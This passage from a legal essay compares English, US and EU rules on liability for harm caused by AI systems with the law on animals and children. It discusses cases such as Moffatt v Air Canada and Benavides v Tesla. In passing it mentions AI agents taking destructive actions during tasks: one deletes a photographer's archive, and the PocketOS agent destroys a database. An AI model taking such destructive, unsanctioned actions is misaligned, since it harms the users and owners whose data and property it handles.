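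A non-delegable duty comes closer to making a careful organisation pay. An organisation with such a duty must protect someone, and cannot discharge the duty by hiring somebody else to do the work. The UKJT's example is a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust would have to pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer, even if the trust itself had taken all reasonable steps.

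The outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces these duties to *Woodland v Essex*, a Supreme Court case about a ten-year-old girl who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Under that decision, a school or hospital is liable for a contractor's negligence, so the rule applies only if somebody was negligent. It also mainly protects people in someone else's care, such as pupils, patients and prisoners, and the photographer was not in anyone's care.

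Most other claims would depend on negligence. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users and developers of narrow applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A company that builds a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable, because other people may use the model in ways the company could not foresee.

The UKJT takes a firmer view of systems that act autonomously. It thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for the resulting harm "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This passage is about causation and does not set out a keeper rule based on what the keeper should have known, though it resembles one. Elsewhere the UKJT says that if nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". A victim would still have to prove that someone owed her a duty and was careless, whereas the keeper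 of a wild animal is liable without proof of either.

In an example from the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a company sells a cleaning robot after rigorous tests in which it never hurt anyone. The robot then injures an infant and nobody can find out why, though it may have mistaken the child for rubbish. The Law Commission thinks the harm is probably foreseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism does not have to be. But the company was not negligent if it took every reasonable precaution. If a pet chimpanzee had injured the child, its keeper would have had to pay damages however well he had trained it.

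The child's family might have a better claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. However, A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UKJT expects the Act to cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. A family could therefore use the Act if a robot running an AI model hurt them, but probably not if the same model hurt them through advice on a website. The Law Commission is reviewing this limit, and HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reported that a public consultation was due in the second half of 2026.

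The UKJT suggests several ways to help a claimant who cannot show why an AI system acted as it did. If the defendant failed to keep records, a judge can draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts can also run the system with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have happened. This approach is a limited version of the German rule for parents, because missing evidence would count against an English company mainly if the company should have kept it.

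The final statement adds an example involving two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI. Both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a harmful level. Even if neither discharge would have done the damage alone, a court could hold both operators liable because each materially contributed to it, and the use of AI would not reduce the second operator's liability.

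The UKJT thinks a developer that has issued updates to deal with risks is more likely to owe a duty to people its application might harm. This could discourage care, since a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to start issuing updates. A&O Shearman replies that failing to fix a known fault would also be risky for the developer, because it makes accidents more likely and might itself be negligent. That reply is persuasive for serious faults, but less so for minor ones that victims would struggle to trace.

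### The United States

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. According to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project will produce principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines" to guide courts, regulators and engineers. The participants include Ketan Ramakrishnan, who would extend the duty of care to some harms from humanlike AI behaviour; Jonathan Zittrain, who helped develop the scheme of Pomeranians and wolves; and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The principles could draw on the rules on animals, which are also common-law tort doctrines, but no state has to follow the principles the institute adopts.

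California changed its law through the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on October 13, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another person or company was at fault.

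AB 316 prevents companies from using the responsibility gap as an excuse, but it does not give victims a new claim. If the photographer sued the developer in California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to delete her archive. But if the developer had run sensible tests and found no such deletions, it could argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, and it might win. The California legislature has written a stricter rule for dog bites in the same code.

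The new section may matter most in front of a jury. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, many of the mock jurors gave the AI some of the blame, and some of them later moved that share to the user or the victim. AB 316 should make it harder for a company's lawyers to encourage jurors to blame the AI. Jurors may still do so on their own, since the section restricts what defendants argue and does not specify who takes the AI's share.

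The English draft considered a similar defence. HSF Kramer reports that the UKJT asked whether an AI system could break the chain of causation between its developer and the harm by learning new behaviour, as an act of God sometimes does. The UKJT thought judges would be slow to accept this, partly because they prefer to find a person who can be held liable. California has a rule against this kind of defence.

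Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers. This resembles the approach of giving each party duties that match what it can do, and differs from animal law, which places liability on a keeper. If only developers and deployers can receive a share of fault, the AI cannot be assigned the 40 per cent imagined in the photographer's case, and the court has to examine what each company did. But a law of this kind does not help a victim when neither the developer nor the deployer was at fault.

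Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 also barred AI from legal personhood, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. All three laws list AI with nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. These lists are among the few places where American legislators mention AI and animals together. Their purpose was to stop courts and officials from giving legal rights to things such as rivers and apes, not to settle who is liable for injuries. The laws rule out suing the AI itself, which would rarely have helped a victim, but they leave open who should pay. A dog's owner, for example, can be strictly liable for harm the dog causes even though the dog isn't a legal person.

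Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, combines the two ideas. It would deny AI legal personality and make the owner or user who employed an AI system responsible for harm it caused, including indirect harm. Developers would be liable for defects under the usual product liability principles. The bill is the closest of these American measures to a keeper rule, and it has the same weakness as holding a self-driving car's owner liable as its keeper.

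### The European Union

European lawmakers came much closer to the rules on children and animals but later moved away from them. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI and law signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. The Parliament's resolution was not a law, and the Commission never proposed the status.

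The same resolution suggested something resembling parental responsibility: the longer a robot's training had lasted, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. An earlier draft had used the words "education" and "teacher", and had said that other parties' responsibility should fall as the robot became more autonomous. The final version dropped that suggestion and said the trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's autonomy. This was an improvement because, although a child's growing independence is a reason to release her parents from responsibility, a company that makes its product more independent has itself increased the risk.

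By October 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI did not need legal personality. It proposed a regulation that would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and made them strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed its updates. Neither group could have used the system's autonomy as a defence.

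The proposal's rules resembled those for animals and children, though it did not draw the comparison. It would have treated high-risk systems much like dangerous species, and its rule for other systems was similar to the German rule for parents and for farmers who keep working animals. It defined an operator as someone who controlled a risk connected with the system and benefited from its operation, which is close to a definition of an animal's keeper. More than one operator could be liable for the same harm.

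The Commission's milder proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, kept the requirement of fault but would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

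The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which national parliaments must write into their own law. It expressly treats software as a product, so a victim does not need to show that the AI was inside a robot or a car. The new directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones.

The directive also requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, people can expect manufacturers to design software so that it does not develop hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour therefore remains liable for the harm this causes. The old directive let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably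 did not exist when it first sold the product. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control.

This is stricter than most rules for keepers of domesticated animals, because the manufacturer can be liable without having known of any dangerous tendency. But the victim still has to prove a defect, which a person injured by a dog doesn't have to do.

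The directive makes that proof easier. Suppose an insulin pump that adjusts its doses by learning from a patient's readings gives her far too much insulin. She can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If it complies but the records are too complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. The patient no longer has to explain how the pump calculated the dose, but she needs more evidence than the injury itself.

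Only individuals can claim under the directive, which excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. PocketOS could not have used it to recover for its database, and the photographer could not use it to recover for a professional archive. Manufacturers can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence could help AI developers when a defect lies in an ability that no test reveals.

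### Two cases against companies

Courts have mostly treated the company behind an AI system as the obvious defendant. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother died when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his tickets. Air Canada later refused the discount because its policy, posted elsewhere on its website, did not allow applications after purchase.

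Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It said it made no difference whether information came from "a static page or a chatbot", in a passage quoted in Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026). The tribunal did not compare the chatbot to an employee, a child or a dog. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The case was small and does not bind English or American judges. HSF Kramer notes that no English court has decided whether an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf.

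*Benavides v Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned him 67 per cent of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

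The jury assigned no share of the fault to Autopilot itself. The claimants argued that Tesla had designed the system defectively and had not warned drivers adequately, so the jury had to judge the company and the driver. The division of fault fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame a careless human more than a machine when both make mistakes, but one verdict is weak evidence, and this driver had plainly stopped watching the road. The verdict also shows that a company can be held liable even when the human bears a large share of the fault.

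### What an explicit keeper rule would change

Lawmakers have practical reasons to prefer negligence and product liability. Judges already know how to apply these rules and can do so without deciding what kind of thing an AI system is. Both rules place liability on a person or company that can pay. They also let a careful company avoid some claims, which matters to governments that want businesses to adopt AI. The Law Commission adds that the law leaves many losses uncompensated when humans cause them, so a gap in liability for AI is not necessarily a problem.

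The article *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that American negligence law can handle many difficult cases if judges do not excuse developers merely because the exact way an injury happened was new or obscure. This argument is right about the PocketOS agent, whose makers could foresee destructive commands. It doesn't help when the harm was foreseeable but everyone took reasonable care, as with the cleaning robot.

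A keeper rule would help mainly in those cases. In England it could also cover pure software, which the Consumer Protection Act probably does not, and in the EU it could cover damage to a photographer's professional archive. The victim would have to identify the AI's keeper and prove that the AI caused the harm, but would not have to prove that the AI was defective. The Law Commission says that one purpose of product liability was to place responsibility on those best able to reduce harm and insure against it. It gave much the same reasons for strict liability when it studied animals in the 1960s.

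The benefit would depend on which rule for animals the legislature copied. The scienter rule would be a mistake, because it would reward developers for not testing and often give victims less than negligence does. A rule like the one for dangerous species would compensate more people, but it could make a small deployer pay for a flaw in a model it could not inspect or repair.

The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating an AI's actions as its deployer's, and attributing the AI's intent to the deployer when the law requires intent. The essay argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm bears all the responsibility. But that party is sometimes the developer. Attributing the AI's intent to the deployer also goes further than animal law, under which an owner may have to pay when a dog bites a child but isn't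 presumed to have intended the bite.

A better version would make both the developer and the deployer keepers of systems that can do serious damage. The victim could then claim from either, and the two could divide the cost. The hardest part would be deciding which systems to include. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have listed them in an annex for the Commission to review at least every six months. Models' hacking abilities have been improving so quickly that even that list might have been out of date before its next review.
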